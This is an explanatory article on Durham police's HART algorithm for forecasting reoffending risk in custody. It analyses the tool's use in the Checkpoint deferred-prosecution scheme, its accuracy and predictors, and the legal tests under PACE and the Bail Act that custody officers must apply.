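# Custody officers as final decision-makers when an algorithm forecasts a suspect's risk

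## What does a custody officer decide, and how did a forecast enter the decision?

In England and Wales, police normally take an arrested person to a police station, where a custody officer, usually a sergeant, becomes responsible for them. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE), the main statute on police detention, an officer who is investigating the offence cannot act as the suspect's custody officer. Someone outside the investigation therefore decides whether the police may hold the suspect and what happens next.

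From 2016, Durham Constabulary, the police force for County Durham and Darlington in north-east England, tested a statistical model meant to help custody officers with part of that job. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) forecast whether an arrested person would offend again within two years. Its developers presented the forecast as advice to the officer, who would still make the decision. Durham's experiment is one of the best-documented British cases for studying whether such forecasts can remain only advisory, in law and in practice.

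### The officer's decisions

Peter Neyroud, a criminologist and former chief constable, called the custody suite the "gateway" to the criminal justice system in *Rethinking the Gateway* (2016), a pamphlet from the Howard League, a penal reform charity. The custody officer's decision there leads to release without charge, diversion or prosecution.

The custody officer makes several separate decisions. When the suspect arrives, the officer decides whether to authorise detention while investigators gather evidence and carry out interviews. If the inquiry needs more time, the officer can release the suspect on bail before charge, with or without conditions. Once there is enough evidence, the officer may charge the suspect or use an out-of-court disposal, such as a caution, which deals with the offence without a prosecution. After a charge, the officer must decide whether to bail the suspect until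 the court date or keep them in custody until a court can sit.

Geoffrey Barnes, the criminologist who built HART, gave an example of the bail decision in a 2018 article from the University of Cambridge. It is 3am on Saturday, and the police have caught a man with drugs. He has no weapon and no record of violent or serious crime. The custody officer can release him on bail in the morning or hold him for two days to make sure he appears in court on Monday.

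The custody officer's power over charging is limited because the Crown Prosecution Service, the national prosecuting authority, decides on charges for more serious offences. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, therefore described the role a little too broadly in writing that the decisions to bail, detain, prosecute or divert all rest with the custody officer. Sheena Urwin was Durham's head of criminal justice, and the work was a Cambridge master's thesis on HART. HART was used in the less serious cases where the police themselves can choose the disposal.

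### Two meanings of "risk assessment"

Custody officers assessed risks to detainees' welfare and to the safety of people in the custody suite long before HART, and they still do. The College of Policing's *Detention and custody risk assessment*, the official guidance for forces, tells officers to consider the risk that detainees present to themselves, staff, other detainees and visitors. The officer asks about illness, medication, mental health and past self-harm, checks the Police National Computer, and enters the risks in the custody record. The result affects, for example, how closely staff watch the cell. The officer reviews the assessment when the detainee's situation changes, for instance after a charge or a refusal of bail.

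HART forecast something different, which was whether a suspect would offend over the next 24 months. High risk meant a new serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence. Moderate risk meant only non-serious offending, and low risk meant no offence. One assessment can easily be high when the other is low. The College of Policing lists a first arrest among the factors that may indicate a raised risk of suicide or self-harm, but Urwin told the BBC in May 2017 (*Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*) that HART was less likely to class suspects with no offending history as high risk. A first-time detainee could therefore need constant observation in the cell and still receive a low-risk forecast.

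### Why Durham wanted a forecast

Before HART, custody officers had a "gravity matrix", a police scoring guide linked to magistrates' sentencing guidelines. Urwin objected that the matrix covered only the seriousness of the current offence and left officers to judge future harm by intuition. Custody suites also had a high turnover of officers, with a different sergeant on each shift, and Urwin expected a forecast to make decisions more consistent. Central government funding for policing in England and Wales had also fallen by £1.7 billion over six years, so forces wanted to concentrate effort on the people likely to cause most harm.

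Durham also had a gap in what it could offer repeat offenders. Routledge (2015) reported in *A Protocol and Experimental Trial* that about 6,200 people accounted for roughly 16,000 arrests in the force area in 2013. Only 145 offenders met the criteria for the force's intensive management scheme. Many of the others received cautions, penalty notices or similar disposals and left custody without structured support, and many went on to reoffend. Gillian Routledge, who worked for the force, wrote the protocol for Checkpoint, a programme to fill this gap.

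Accounts differ on what the forecast was for. Lawrence Sherman, a Cambridge criminologist involved in HART's development, told the BBC that it could inform decisions to hold a suspect for a few more hours, to grant bail before charge, or to remand a suspect after charge. In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee in December 2017, Urwin said that, despite the public discussion of bail and custody, the model supported decisions about rehabilitation and out-of-court disposals. The committee's report, *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), also described HART as a tool to help officers decide who was eligible for deferred prosecution. According to the Law Gazette, Michael Barton, Durham's chief constable, told a Law Society hearing in 2018 that the main purpose was to ensure that people selected for Checkpoint did not go on to commit serious crimes.

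The narrower account better describes what happened, because Sherman was listing possible uses, whereas every description of a working procedure concerns Checkpoint.

### Checkpoint and the moderate-risk rule

Checkpoint offered suspects a deferred prosecution under a four-month contract. The police dropped the prosecution if the suspect completed the contract, and anyone who broke it faced prosecution for the original offence. Routledge chose four months because prosecutors had a six-month limit for these offences and would need time to prepare a case against someone who failed.

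Staff called navigators, who were not police officers, would assess each person's needs and agree four or five conditions. Two were compulsory: not reoffending, and attending a restorative justice meeting if the victim wanted one. The rest depended on the person's circumstances and might include drug or alcohol treatment or help with housing. Barton reported that fewer than 5% of participants had failed the contract by the time of the 2018 hearing.

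Routledge's protocol set ten conditions for entry. The suspect had to be at least 18, live in the force area and have committed an eligible offence there, and there had to be enough evidence to charge. The protocol excluded domestic and hate-related offences. The ninth condition was a moderate-risk forecast.

Under the plan, the sergeant in the custody suite would first confirm that the evidence was sufficient and that the offence was on the approved list. The model would then forecast the suspect's risk. The police would prosecute suspects with a high forecast. Suspects with a low forecast would also stay out of Checkpoint and follow the normal route, because they were unlikely to reoffend and the navigators had limited time. For a suspect with a moderate forecast, the sergeant would check the remaining conditions, read out a prepared script and ask for consent. A computer would then randomly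 assign half of the consenting suspects to Checkpoint and half to a control group that went through the ordinary process.

Random assignment was meant to test whether Checkpoint reduced reoffending, and Routledge wanted about 800 participants. A more favourable forecast could leave a suspect worse off, because someone forecast as low risk lost the chance of a deferred prosecution that someone forecast as moderate risk might receive. Routledge expected 80 high, 245 moderate and 175 low forecasts among 500 offenders a month, so the forecast would exclude slightly more than half of them before anyone considered the other conditions.

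### When officers first saw the forecasts

The University of Cambridge dates HART's installation to mid-2016, but the system hid the model's forecasts from custody officers between 20 September and 9 November that year. During that period, Urwin had the officers record their own blind forecasts, to compare them with the model's without either influencing the other.

In May 2017 Urwin told the BBC that HART had not affected custody sergeants' decisions during the trial period. Urwin expected live use to begin within two or three months, and the plan was to give officers access to forecasts in a random selection of cases. In December 2017 Urwin told the UK Parliament committee that sergeants sometimes went against the forecast, which suggests they could see it by then. These accounts don't date the change, but they indicate that officers first saw live forecasts between May and December 2017.

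Other sources agree with this only roughly. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* (WIRED UK, 2018) dates the first use to 2017, while *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 2018. *AI can predict reoffending, university study finds* (Walker, 2022) reports that the comparison of officers with the model covered cases from September 2016 to October 2017. Officers may still have seen forecasts before October 2017, since they could have entered their own prediction first and seen the model's afterwards.

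Under Routledge's timetable, Checkpoint's randomised trial was to start in November 2015, with a moderate forecast as an entry condition. If forecasts had no effect on decisions before May 2017, the force cannot have applied that condition as written during the first part of the programme.

### Advice, or a gate to Checkpoint?

In decision support, a person makes the decision and treats a model's output as one input among others, whereas in an automated decision the output settles the outcome without a person weighing the case. HART's developers firmly classed it as decision support. Oswald, Grace and colleagues, including Urwin and Barnes, wrote in the 2017 summary of their article *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018) that officers would keep their discretion well into the future and that the model "will not fetter the options available to them". They reasoned that HART used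 only Durham's own records, while officers could consult other databases and had local knowledge of the person, the area or the case that was missing from the model's data. They wrote that officers would "frequently" have information that overrode the prediction, and that officers had to apply their own judgement.

This is a good argument for letting officers depart from a forecast, but it does not establish that they were free to do so. According to the same summary, HART was developed partly to make suspects with a moderate forecast eligible for Checkpoint. An eligibility rule is hard to reconcile with the assurance, because if the programme admits only suspects with moderate forecasts, an officer's disagreement with a high forecast does not make the suspect eligible, however good the officer's reasons.

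Most accounts say that the forecast limited who could join Checkpoint. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reported that people with high or low forecasts could not join. *Forecasting General Offending in Durham*, an undated set of slides about the model and the trial, shows enrolment with all low and high forecasts removed. Urwin's evidence to the UK Parliament committee is mixed. Urwin agreed that, during the experimental phase, the cautious design might shut out people who would have suited Checkpoint, and said that sergeants would be able to consider all offenders once that phase ended. But when the chair asked whether sergeants ever placed someone on the programme after the algorithm had rated that person unsuitable, Urwin said that they did, but had no figures.

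Most likely, the force used the forecast to rule suspects in or out during the trial, and sergeants made exceptions. The number of exceptions is unknown. Regular exceptions would support the developers' assurance, but only a handful in four years would make it nearly meaningless for anyone with a high forecast.

Officers had more freedom to keep suspects out of the trial than to bring them in. A suspect entered only if a sergeant made the referral, and sergeants' own views of risk appear to have affected whether they did. According to the slides, sergeants referred 30% of the suspects they thought moderate risk, 10% of those they thought low risk and 5% of those they thought high risk. The slides also say that sergeants were reluctant to refer low-risk suspects because random assignment might put them in the control group. The percentages come without counts and appear shortly before a simulation,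 so they may be estimates.

Durham encouraged its officers to do "the right thing" on their own judgement, but the protocol lists as a risk to Checkpoint that they would use this discretion to override the forecast, the random assignment or both. Routledge proposed tracking cases closely to limit such overrides. This is sound experimental practice, because a trial's results are unreliable if its staff choose the participants. But it also gave the force a research reason to discourage the overrides on which the developers' assurance depended.

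### Scale of use and closure

*FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, published in 2022 by Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, draws on a freedom of information request. It reports that Durham used HART to assess 12,200 people 22,265 times between 2016 and 2021, producing 12,262 moderate, 7,111 low and 3,292 high forecasts. These forecasts add up to 22,665, which is 400 more than the stated total, so one of the numbers must be wrong. Fair Trials also describes the 3,292 high forecasts as people, but they almost certainly count assessments and could include the same person several times, because the three categories together far exceed the number of people assessed.

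On this breakdown, about 54% of forecasts were moderate and 46% fell outside the group eligible for Checkpoint. HART did not necessarily keep 46% of suspects off the programme, because some would have failed another condition anyway, and officers could not see the forecasts during some of the months covered. Durham did not release the numbers needed to measure HART's effect, which are how many people it diverted or prosecuted after an assessment. Fair Trials writes of HART "deciding" whether people faced charges, but its figures do not establish that.

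The sources also disagree about when Durham stopped using HART. Walker reported that the force stopped in September 2020, after the research project finished, because of the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements. Fair Trials quotes the same explanation but says the force used the tool until 2021. Kent and colleagues also give 2021, but they cite Fair Trials for the closure, so they add no independent support. September 2020 is more specific and comes with the force's own explanation. The later year may reflect the period the information request covered.

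### Comparable forecasts today

HART did not obviously lead to wider adoption, although UK Parliament noted in 2018 that the police inspectorate thought wider use of the technology could improve effectiveness and free up officers' time. Eight years later, Kent and colleagues discuss HART in the past tense and name no UK force with a similar forecast in custody. However, they analyse the ethics of four instruments and do not survey forces. They also point out that the justice system is not transparent about its use of such tools, so a force could be using a custody forecast that their article does not mention.

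The risk tools that Kent and colleagues do find in current police use serve other purposes. Specialist officers in all 43 forces in England and Wales use the Active Risk Management System to supervise registered sex offenders in the community. An officer rates 11 factors, combines them with a statistical score and sets a priority level that influences how often the police visit. Many forces also use the DASH checklist when responding to domestic abuse. Its designers intended it to structure the conversation between officer and victim, not to predict anything. But Kent and colleagues count it as predictive in practice, because the resulting grade determines which victims receive coordinated support, and those graded standard or medium typically get little or no specialist follow-up.

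## How is the forecast made, and what does it leave out?

HART is a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees. Each tree sorts suspects by a series of questions. It might split them by age, then split the younger ones by number of earlier arrests, and so on until each branch ends in one of the three forecasts. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its data. A forest reduces this problem by combining many trees, each built from a different part of the records.

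### From custody records to votes

HART's builders used about 104,000 custody events that Durham recorded from 2008 to 2012, according to Urwin. A custody event is one arrest and the decision that followed it, so a person arrested ten times appears ten times. For each event, the data included what the force had on record at the time and any offences it recorded against the person over the next 24 months.

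The model has 34 predictors, and 26 describe the person's history with the police. These include age at first offence, the number of earlier offences of various kinds, the years since the latest one, and how many times the person has been in custody before. Three predictors describe the current arrest, but only the number of offences and whether any involve violence or property. The other five are age, gender, two codes for the person's home area, and the number of intelligence reports the force holds on the person.

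The software built 509 trees, each from a random selection of custody events and a random selection of predictors. When a new suspect arrives, the system runs the suspect's details through every tree. Each tree classifies the suspect as high, moderate or low risk, and the most common classification becomes the forecast.

The winning label does not need a majority, and the forecast is the same whether it wins by one vote or by hundreds. Two invented suspects show the effect:

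| | High votes | Moderate votes | Low votes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect A | 171 | 170 | 168 | High |
| Suspect B | 480 | 20 | 9 | High |

If one tree had voted moderate instead of high, suspect A would have received a moderate forecast and met the risk condition for Checkpoint. Kent and colleagues call risk thresholds essentially arbitrary, and this one-vote margin is a clear example.

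Real cases can be almost as close. Urwin gives the votes for nine people arrested in 2013. One received 248 high votes, 242 moderate and 19 low, and the police did not arrest that person again within two years. Another received 414 high votes, 87 moderate and 8 low. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* identifies this person as a 24-year-old man who was later convicted of murder. Forecasts with wide margins can also be wrong. One person received 454 low votes, but the police later arrested that person for rape, although they took no further action. Urwin chose the nine cases to illustrate types of error, so they don't show how often the vote was close.

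The 414 high votes are 81% of the total, but this share of the votes is not the probability that the man would commit a serious offence.

According to Oswald and colleagues, the forest has more than 4.2 million decision points, or over 8,000 per tree. They thought that Durham could publish them all, but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time. Nobody could check a HART forecast by working through it on paper, as a sergeant can with the gravity matrix.

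### Which errors the force preferred

Every forecasting model makes errors, but its builders can choose which kinds to reduce. Durham wanted above all to avoid a low forecast for someone who went on to commit a serious offence, which Urwin calls a very dangerous error. A high forecast for someone with no later offence is a very cautious error. The force decided how much worse one kind of error was than another, and the builders set up the model accordingly.

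In a simplified example with only two outcomes, suppose the force considers a missed serious offender three times as bad as a false alarm, and a suspect has a probability *p* of committing a serious offence. The expected harm is 3*p* for a low forecast and 1 − *p* for a high one, so a high forecast does less expected harm whenever *p* is above 25%. If the two errors were equally bad, *p* would have to be above 50%. In a random forest, modellers can get a similar result by giving serious offenders a larger share of the sample behind each tree, so that more trees vote high.

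Modellers can weight some errors more heavily than others in most forecasting methods, for instance by moving the cut-off for a high score, although Urwin describes this feature as unique to random forests. Using random forests did not require Durham to prefer cautious errors.

In the construction data, HART made 2.8 wrong high-risk forecasts for every serious offender it rated moderate or low risk. In written evidence to the UK Parliament in April 2017, Oswald and Urwin described the model as "designed to overestimate the risk". Kent and colleagues treat this as a value judgement inside the model, and argue that the right balance between false alarms and missed offenders depends on what happens to the person. More false alarms may be acceptable if a high forecast leads to extra protection for possible victims of domestic abuse, but not if it leads to detention before trial.

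Under Checkpoint, a cautious error could either help or harm a suspect. Someone who would not have offended again could become eligible for a deferred prosecution if wrongly forecast as moderate risk, but not if wrongly forecast as high risk. The terms "cautious" and "dangerous" describe an error's risk to the public and give little indication of its consequences for the suspect.

### What the construction data show

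Random forests come with a built-in check. For each tree, the software sets aside some of the custody events and then tests the tree on them. Urwin used the results to compare HART's forecasts with what happened over the following two years. Each figure below is a percentage of all custody events:

| Forecast | Serious offence | Only non-serious offending | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
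| High | 8.12 | 6.80 | 1.80 | 16.72 |
| Moderate | 2.25 | 34.09 | 12.19 | 48.53 |
| Low | 0.82 | 7.65 | 26.28 | 34.75 |
| Total | 11.18 | 48.54 | 40.27 | 100 |

The forecast matched the outcome in 68.5% of cases, which is the sum of the three figures on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. High forecasts were much less accurate. They made up 16.72% of all cases, and 8.12% of all cases had both a high forecast and a later serious offence. About 49% of high forecasts (8.12 / 16.72) were therefore right in the strict sense.

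Most of the other people with a high forecast did offend, but less seriously. Adding the 6.80% who committed only non-serious offences brings the share with any new offence to about 89%. Among people with a low forecast, about 2.4% committed a serious offence (0.82 divided by 34.75).

The data can count someone as having committed a serious offence without a conviction. Urwin's three examples of very dangerous errors all concern people whom the police later arrested for serious offences. The police took no further action in two of the cases, and a court found the defendant not guilty in the third, but all three people still count as serious offenders in the figures. Kent and colleagues note more generally that the accuracy of such a tool measures how well it predicts recorded outcomes, which may differ from what people did.

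### The test on 2013 cases

In 2016, Urwin tested the finished model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which Barnes had used to build it. Nobody had seen a forecast in 2013, so the forecasts could not have affected how the police treated these suspects. The comparison with the construction data is as follows:

| Measure | 2008–2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts that were correct | 68.5% | 62.8% |
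| Serious offenders who had a high forecast | 72.6% | 52.75% |
| High forecasts followed by a serious offence | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| High forecasts followed by any offence | 89.2% | 87.9% |
| Low forecasts followed by no offence | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| Low forecasts followed by a serious offence | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Models usually do worse on new data. Urwin points out that an earlier random forest for people on probation in the United States lost 8.3 percentage points of overall accuracy in a similar test, compared with 5.7 for HART. HART also did better than the simplest alternative, forecasting moderate risk for every suspect, which would have been right 48% of the time in 2013.

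The fall in detection of serious offenders is more worrying. A serious offence followed about 1,765 of the custody events. HART had forecast high risk in 931 of these cases, moderate risk in about 726 and low risk in 108, so its forecast was too low in almost half of them.

The same 509 trees made the forecasts for the 2013 suspects and the earlier ones, so the error rates changed because the suspects were different. Urwin also says the suspects differed, but adds that the model responded by becoming more cautious. Overall, cautious errors did rise from 20.8% to 25.8% of all cases, while dangerous errors rose only from 10.7% to 11.4%. For serious offending, however, the balance became less cautious. Serious offences after a moderate forecast more than doubled, from 2.25% to 4.88% of all cases, and the number of wrong high forecasts for each missed serious offender fell from 2.8 to 2.2.

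The change in suspects is only a partial explanation. Violence and sexual offences were a growing share of recorded crime in Durham, and HART classed almost all sexual offences as serious, but the share of custody events followed by a serious offence rose only from 11.2% to 11.9%. The original estimate was probably also too favourable. The same people appear repeatedly in the data, so the software could test a tree on one arrest after building it from another arrest of the same person.

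Checkpoint drew its participants from the moderate group, and Durham's chief constable said the forecast's main purpose was to keep future serious offenders out. In the 2013 data, however, 9.6% of people with a moderate forecast went on to commit a serious offence, more than twice the 4.6% estimated from the construction data. The rate among people who joined Checkpoint may have been lower, because the programme also excluded some types of offence.

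The evaluation used new data but was not independent, because Urwin worked for Durham and Barnes supervised the thesis. Kent and colleagues advise forces to consider independent assessments instead of relying on developers, though here the insiders did publish the unflattering results. Accuracy later fell further, to 53.8% overall for cases from September 2016 to October 2017 (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*).

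### Where 88% and 98% came from

Press reports gave much higher figures. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that HART's predictions were right 98% of the time for low-risk suspects and 88% of the time for high-risk suspects.

Both numbers more likely come from the 2013 test than from the construction data, which would give 89% and 98%. In the test, no offence followed 12.06% of the high forecasts, so an offence of some kind followed 87.9%. A serious offence followed 2.38% of the low forecasts, so 97.6% had no serious offence.

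The arithmetic is correct, but the press reports counted forecasts as right under a looser definition than HART's own. By HART's definitions, 33.8% of high forecasts and 78.6% of low forecasts were right. A custody officer who had read the press figures could easily have believed that nearly nine in ten high-risk suspects would commit a serious offence, when about one in three did.

The 98% figure should also be compared with the rate for all suspects in the 2013 data, about 88% of whom had no serious offence in the next two years. The chance of a serious offence was therefore about 12% for all suspects and 2.4% for those with a low forecast. This is useful information, but the increase from 88% to 98% is less impressive than 98% alone. Urwin wrote that Durham could be "98% sure" of avoiding the worst outcome if officers followed the forecast, but that assurance covers only people with a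 low forecast, whom the Checkpoint rule excluded.

### What the model left out

According to Oswald and colleagues, HART used only Durham's records. It had no data from other police forces, local agencies, the Police National Computer (criminal records) or the Police National Database (intelligence from across the country). A suspect with a long record in a neighbouring force area could therefore look like a first-time offender.

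The model also left out much of what Durham knew. Oswald and Urwin told Parliament that it did not use police records of incidents, and that it used only the number of intelligence reports, not their content. In the 2013 data, people with a low forecast had an average of 1.6 reports, compared with 46.6 for moderate and 70.9 for high. Urwin acknowledged that the count took no account of the quality or truth of the reports, and that critics regard police intelligence as partly guesswork and hearsay. The number also depends partly on how closely officers watch someone, so past police attention could raise a person's forecast.

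None of the predictors covered a suspect's housing, work, addiction or mental health, although Checkpoint was meant to address problems in some of these areas. The model also used little information about the current offence. In the 2013 data, 41% of people with a low forecast were in custody for a violent offence, compared with 34% of those with a high forecast. Urwin suggests that many of the low-risk cases were common assaults, often linked to domestic abuse. People in the low group were forecast as low risk because they had short records, with an average of fewer than one earlier offence, compared with 32 in the high group.

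The outcome data had similar gaps because they too came from Durham's systems. Someone who moved away and offended elsewhere could appear to have stopped offending. Oswald and Urwin noted that if officers always act on a high forecast and the person goes to prison, nobody can tell whether the forecast was right, because the person has had little opportunity to offend.

Urwin thought national data would largely solve the problem of missing records and improve accuracy. But the force would have to weigh a possibly small improvement against the cost of preparing the data.

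### Postcodes and Mosaic profiles

The most disputed predictors were the two codes for a suspect's home area. One used the first half of the postcode and distinguished the 25 most common areas in County Durham. The other was a Mosaic code, which sorts neighbourhoods and households into social types.

The thesis listed the Mosaic code in 2016, but the source of the data received little attention until Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham* (2018). The privacy campaign group found that the data came from Experian, a company best known for credit checks, which sells Mosaic mainly for marketing. Experian compiles the profiles from sources such as exam results, energy use and benefit claims. Fair Trials lists categories including "Asian Heritage", "Disconnected Youth" and "Low Income Workers". Experian describes the last group as having few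 qualifications and watching a lot of television.

One objection to using a suspect's home area is that the forecast could rise because of how other people there live or behave. Liberty, a human rights group, told MPs that predictions using gender and home area could be "discriminatory", according to the BBC's *Police warned about using algorithms to decide who's locked up*. In a passage that Big Brother Watch quotes, the developers themselves warned of a related feedback loop, in which the police concentrate on areas with high forecasts and arrest more people there, and those arrests enter the data for the next version of the model.

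Durham used HART in custody and not to plan patrols, so the full feedback loop was a future risk. But the model had already learned from 2008–2012 records, which reflected where officers had chosen to patrol and whom they had chosen to arrest.

One of the developers' defences, in a draft paper quoted in *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, was that where someone lives may be relevant because of the aims of Checkpoint. This would be a good reason to consider a person's area when choosing support, but it is a weaker reason to use it in forecasting serious offences, because a high forecast kept people off Checkpoint.

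Urwin argued more broadly that a force can remove any predictor, but may then make more errors, including errors that harm victims. Urwin added that custody officers have biases too, so it is fairer to compare the model with their existing decisions than with a perfect model. That comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that these two predictors were worth keeping. Urwin also argued that a model reflects the justice system as it is and will change when the system does, but this is true only if the force keeps rebuilding the model with new data.

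To test whether the two codes improved the forecasts, the developers could have built the forest without them and compared the errors. Urwin instead tested whether forecasts differed between postcodes, and found that they did. That result does not isolate the effect of the postcode, because people in different areas may also differ in age and criminal record.

The forecast could treat racial groups unequally, although Durham pointed out that ethnicity was not a predictor and Urwin noted that 97% of the force's arrestees were white. Kent and colleagues warn that a complex model can still pick up race through related data after race is removed, and a category called "Asian Heritage" is an obvious way for that to happen. The small number of minority suspects also makes unequal treatment harder to detect. Three per cent of the 2013 sample is about 450 custody events, and only a fraction of those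 would have had a high forecast.

By September 2017, the developers planned to update HART with newer data and remove one of the two area codes. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reported that they would remove the ordinary postcode, which would have left the Mosaic code in place. Big Brother Watch read the same draft paper and found that it did not specify which code.

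## What must the officer weigh by law?

HART produced a single forecast for each suspect, but a custody officer makes several decisions about the same person, and PACE sets a different test for each. Some tests include the risk of further offending. A forecast of offending has little bearing on the others, which depend on the evidence, on whether the suspect will come to court, or on the suspect's own safety.

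### Detention before charge

According to the College of Policing's *Response, arrest and detention*, the arresting officer must have reasonable grounds for believing that the arrest is necessary. The custody officer then makes a separate decision under section 37 of PACE.

Under the current text of section 37, *Duties of custody officer before charge* (2022), the officer must first decide whether there is enough evidence to charge the suspect with the offence that led to the arrest. If there is not, the officer must release the suspect unless there are reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary to secure or preserve evidence, or to obtain it by questioning. The officer must record the grounds for detention in writing as soon as practicable, normally in front of the suspect.

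That exception does not mention the risk of reoffending. The police must release even a suspect who is very likely to offend again if they cannot yet charge them and do not need to detain them to gather evidence, for example by finishing an interview. Lawrence Sherman's suggestion that HART could inform a decision to hold someone for a few more hours therefore has no clear basis in section 37.

### Bail before charge

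An officer who releases a suspect before charge must also decide whether to impose bail, which obliges the suspect to return and can carry conditions. Since 28 October 2022, PACE has required that release be on bail if the case meets certain pre-conditions, and without bail otherwise.

Under the pre-conditions summarised in *Bail*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for its prosecutors, bail must be "necessary and proportionate", and the police should consider a list of statutory factors and any views the victim has expressed. The law firm Holborn Adams lists the purposes of bail as securing the suspect's return, preventing further offending, safeguarding complainants, witnesses and the suspect, and managing risk to the public. Officers must also have regard to statutory guidance from the College of Policing.

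A forecast of offending is relevant to two of these five purposes, preventing offences and managing public risk. But the officer must also judge whether bail would reduce the risk. For example, a condition to stay away from a former partner may protect that person, but does little to stop a suspect from stealing from shops. HART's forecast did not identify a likely victim or type of offence beyond the broad category of serious offences, so it gave the officer little help in choosing conditions.

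### Charge, or an alternative to prosecution

Once there is enough evidence, the officer can charge the suspect, release them without charge, or bail or detain them while a prosecutor decides on the charge. Section 37(7A) makes this choice "that of the custody officer".

The *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* (PACE) also gives the custody officer's decisions some protection from superiors. Under section 39(6), if a higher-ranking officer gives a direction that conflicts with the custody officer's decision, the custody officer must refer the matter at once to a superintendent responsible for the station. The Act has no equivalent procedure for when the custody officer disagrees with a forecast.

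The Director's Guidance on Charging, which the CPS publishes and the police must follow, lets the custody officer decide only some charges. Broadly, the police can charge offences that only magistrates can try, and some mid-level offences if they expect a guilty plea and a sentence within the magistrates' powers. Prosecutors decide the rest, including all offences that only the Crown Court can try.

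Prosecutors first consider whether the evidence is strong enough and then whether a prosecution is in the public interest. If the full file is not ready and the suspect poses a bail risk, they may instead apply the Threshold Test, which has five conditions, according to Solicitor News. A suspect's risk can therefore affect the timing of a charge.

The public-interest stage matters most for Checkpoint, because an out-of-court disposal replaces a prosecution that the evidence would support. The Code for Crown Prosecutors covers the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, harm to the victim, the suspect's age and maturity, the effect on the community, and whether prosecution would be proportionate. The likelihood of repeated offending is part of culpability.

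Marion Oswald, a legal scholar who had also written about HART with its developers, accepts that some assessment of risk is unavoidable here. Oswald (2018) writes in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* that referral to a scheme like Durham's involves judging both future risk and personal circumstances, and that the decision could easily rest on a hunch. A forecast can reasonably inform that decision. But under Checkpoint's moderate-risk rule, it could exclude a suspect before the sergeant had considered the victim, the suspect's maturity or whether a prosecution was proportionate.

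### Refusing bail after charge

Under section 38, *Duties of custody officer after charge*, the officer must release a charged adult, with or without bail, unless a listed exception applies. Most of the exceptions require the officer to have reasonable grounds for believing either that the person will fail to appear in court or that detention is necessary for a stated purpose, such as preventing an offence. Separate rules apply to murder charges and to some people with previous convictions for the most serious offences.

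For most of these grounds, section 38(2A) requires the officer to have regard to the same considerations as a court deciding on bail. The *Bail Act 1976* (1976) lists them as follows:

- the nature and seriousness of the offence, and the probable sentence;
- the defendant's character, record, associations and community ties;
- the defendant's behaviour on earlier grants of bail;
- the strength of the evidence;
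- the risk of physical or mental injury to others, if there are substantial grounds for believing that the defendant would offend on bail.

The list ends with any other considerations that appear relevant. The *Sentencing Act 2026* (2026) added three facts about the defendant: whether they are pregnant, are the primary carer for another person, or have been a victim of domestic abuse. The Ministry of Justice's *Circular No. 2026/01* (2026) gives the start date as 22 March 2026 and notes that courts could already consider these facts where relevant. The CPS guidance says that the 2026 provisions apply to people convicted on or after that date, so it is unclear whether they apply at the custody desk, where nobody has yet been tried for the new charge. The uncertainty makes little practical difference, because a custody officer can consider the same facts as other relevant considerations.

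Under most of the exceptions to bail, a court cannot remand an adult who has no real prospect of immediate imprisonment. Section 38(2A) expressly excludes that rule from the custody officer's decision, so the police can lawfully hold someone overnight whom a court would have to release in the morning.

### Extra rules for children

PACE treats everyone under 18 as a juvenile. An officer can refuse a juvenile bail on the same grounds as an adult, although the drug-sample ground has a minimum age. The officer can also refuse bail if there are reasonable grounds for believing that the juvenile ought to stay in detention in their own interests.

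After refusing a child bail, the officer must arrange for the child to move to local authority accommodation, with two exceptions. The first is when the move is impracticable. The second is when the child is at least 12, no secure accommodation is available, and other local authority accommodation would not adequately protect the public from serious harm. For a child charged with a violent, sexual or terrorism offence, serious harm means death or serious injury from further offences of those kinds. The officer must certify for the court whichever exception applies.

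The officer's decision depends partly on what the council can offer. In a 2021 case about a 16-year-old held at Lewisham police station, the Court of Appeal found that Waltham Forest council lacked a reasonable system for responding to police requests, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council did not have reasonable system in place*. A forecast of a child's risk would not help a sergeant who could not find the child a bed. Durham's procedure did not involve the rules for children because Checkpoint accepted only adults.

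### Why likely reoffending is not the legal test

Under section 38, the officer must decide whether there are reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary to prevent an offence. Oswald argues that a forecast can be relevant to this decision without settling it, because the risk of offending "does not represent the question to be answered".

HART forecast offending over 24 months, but police detention after charge lasts only until a court can sit. The 2013 rates for suspects with high forecasts were 87.9% for any new offence and 33.8% for a serious one. If the risk stayed constant over the two years, the chance of a new offence during a two-day weekend would be about 0.6%, and of a serious one about 0.1%. Over four weeks on bail before a first hearing, the chances would be about 8% and 1.6%.

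This calculation is crude because the risk may be much higher soon after an arrest, especially for someone who steals to pay for drugs. But the officer needs a reason to think so, and a two-year forecast does not provide one.

Necessity also requires a comparison with the alternatives. A suspect may be likely to offend if released without conditions, but much less likely to do so under a curfew. HART made the same forecast whichever option the officer was considering.

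A low forecast can be more useful than a high one because release is the default. A low forecast gives the officer some evidence that detention is not needed to prevent an offence, while a high forecast does not establish that it is. Even with a low forecast, the officer might refuse bail for another reason, such as the suspect's history of missed court dates.

Defenders of forecasting can fairly say that officers have to estimate the risk somehow, and that their intuition may be worse. Oswald does not dispute that a model may predict better than an officer who has the same information, but worries that people will start to judge the whole decision by the forecast. In one of Oswald's examples, an officer bails a woman with a medium-risk forecast, and she reoffends. The release may look like a mistake afterwards, but at the time she had strong family ties and a plan to deal with her drug problem.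 Under the College of Policing's risk principles, which Oswald quotes, reviewers should ask whether a decision was reasonable in the circumstances at the time.

### One suspect, tested against each ground

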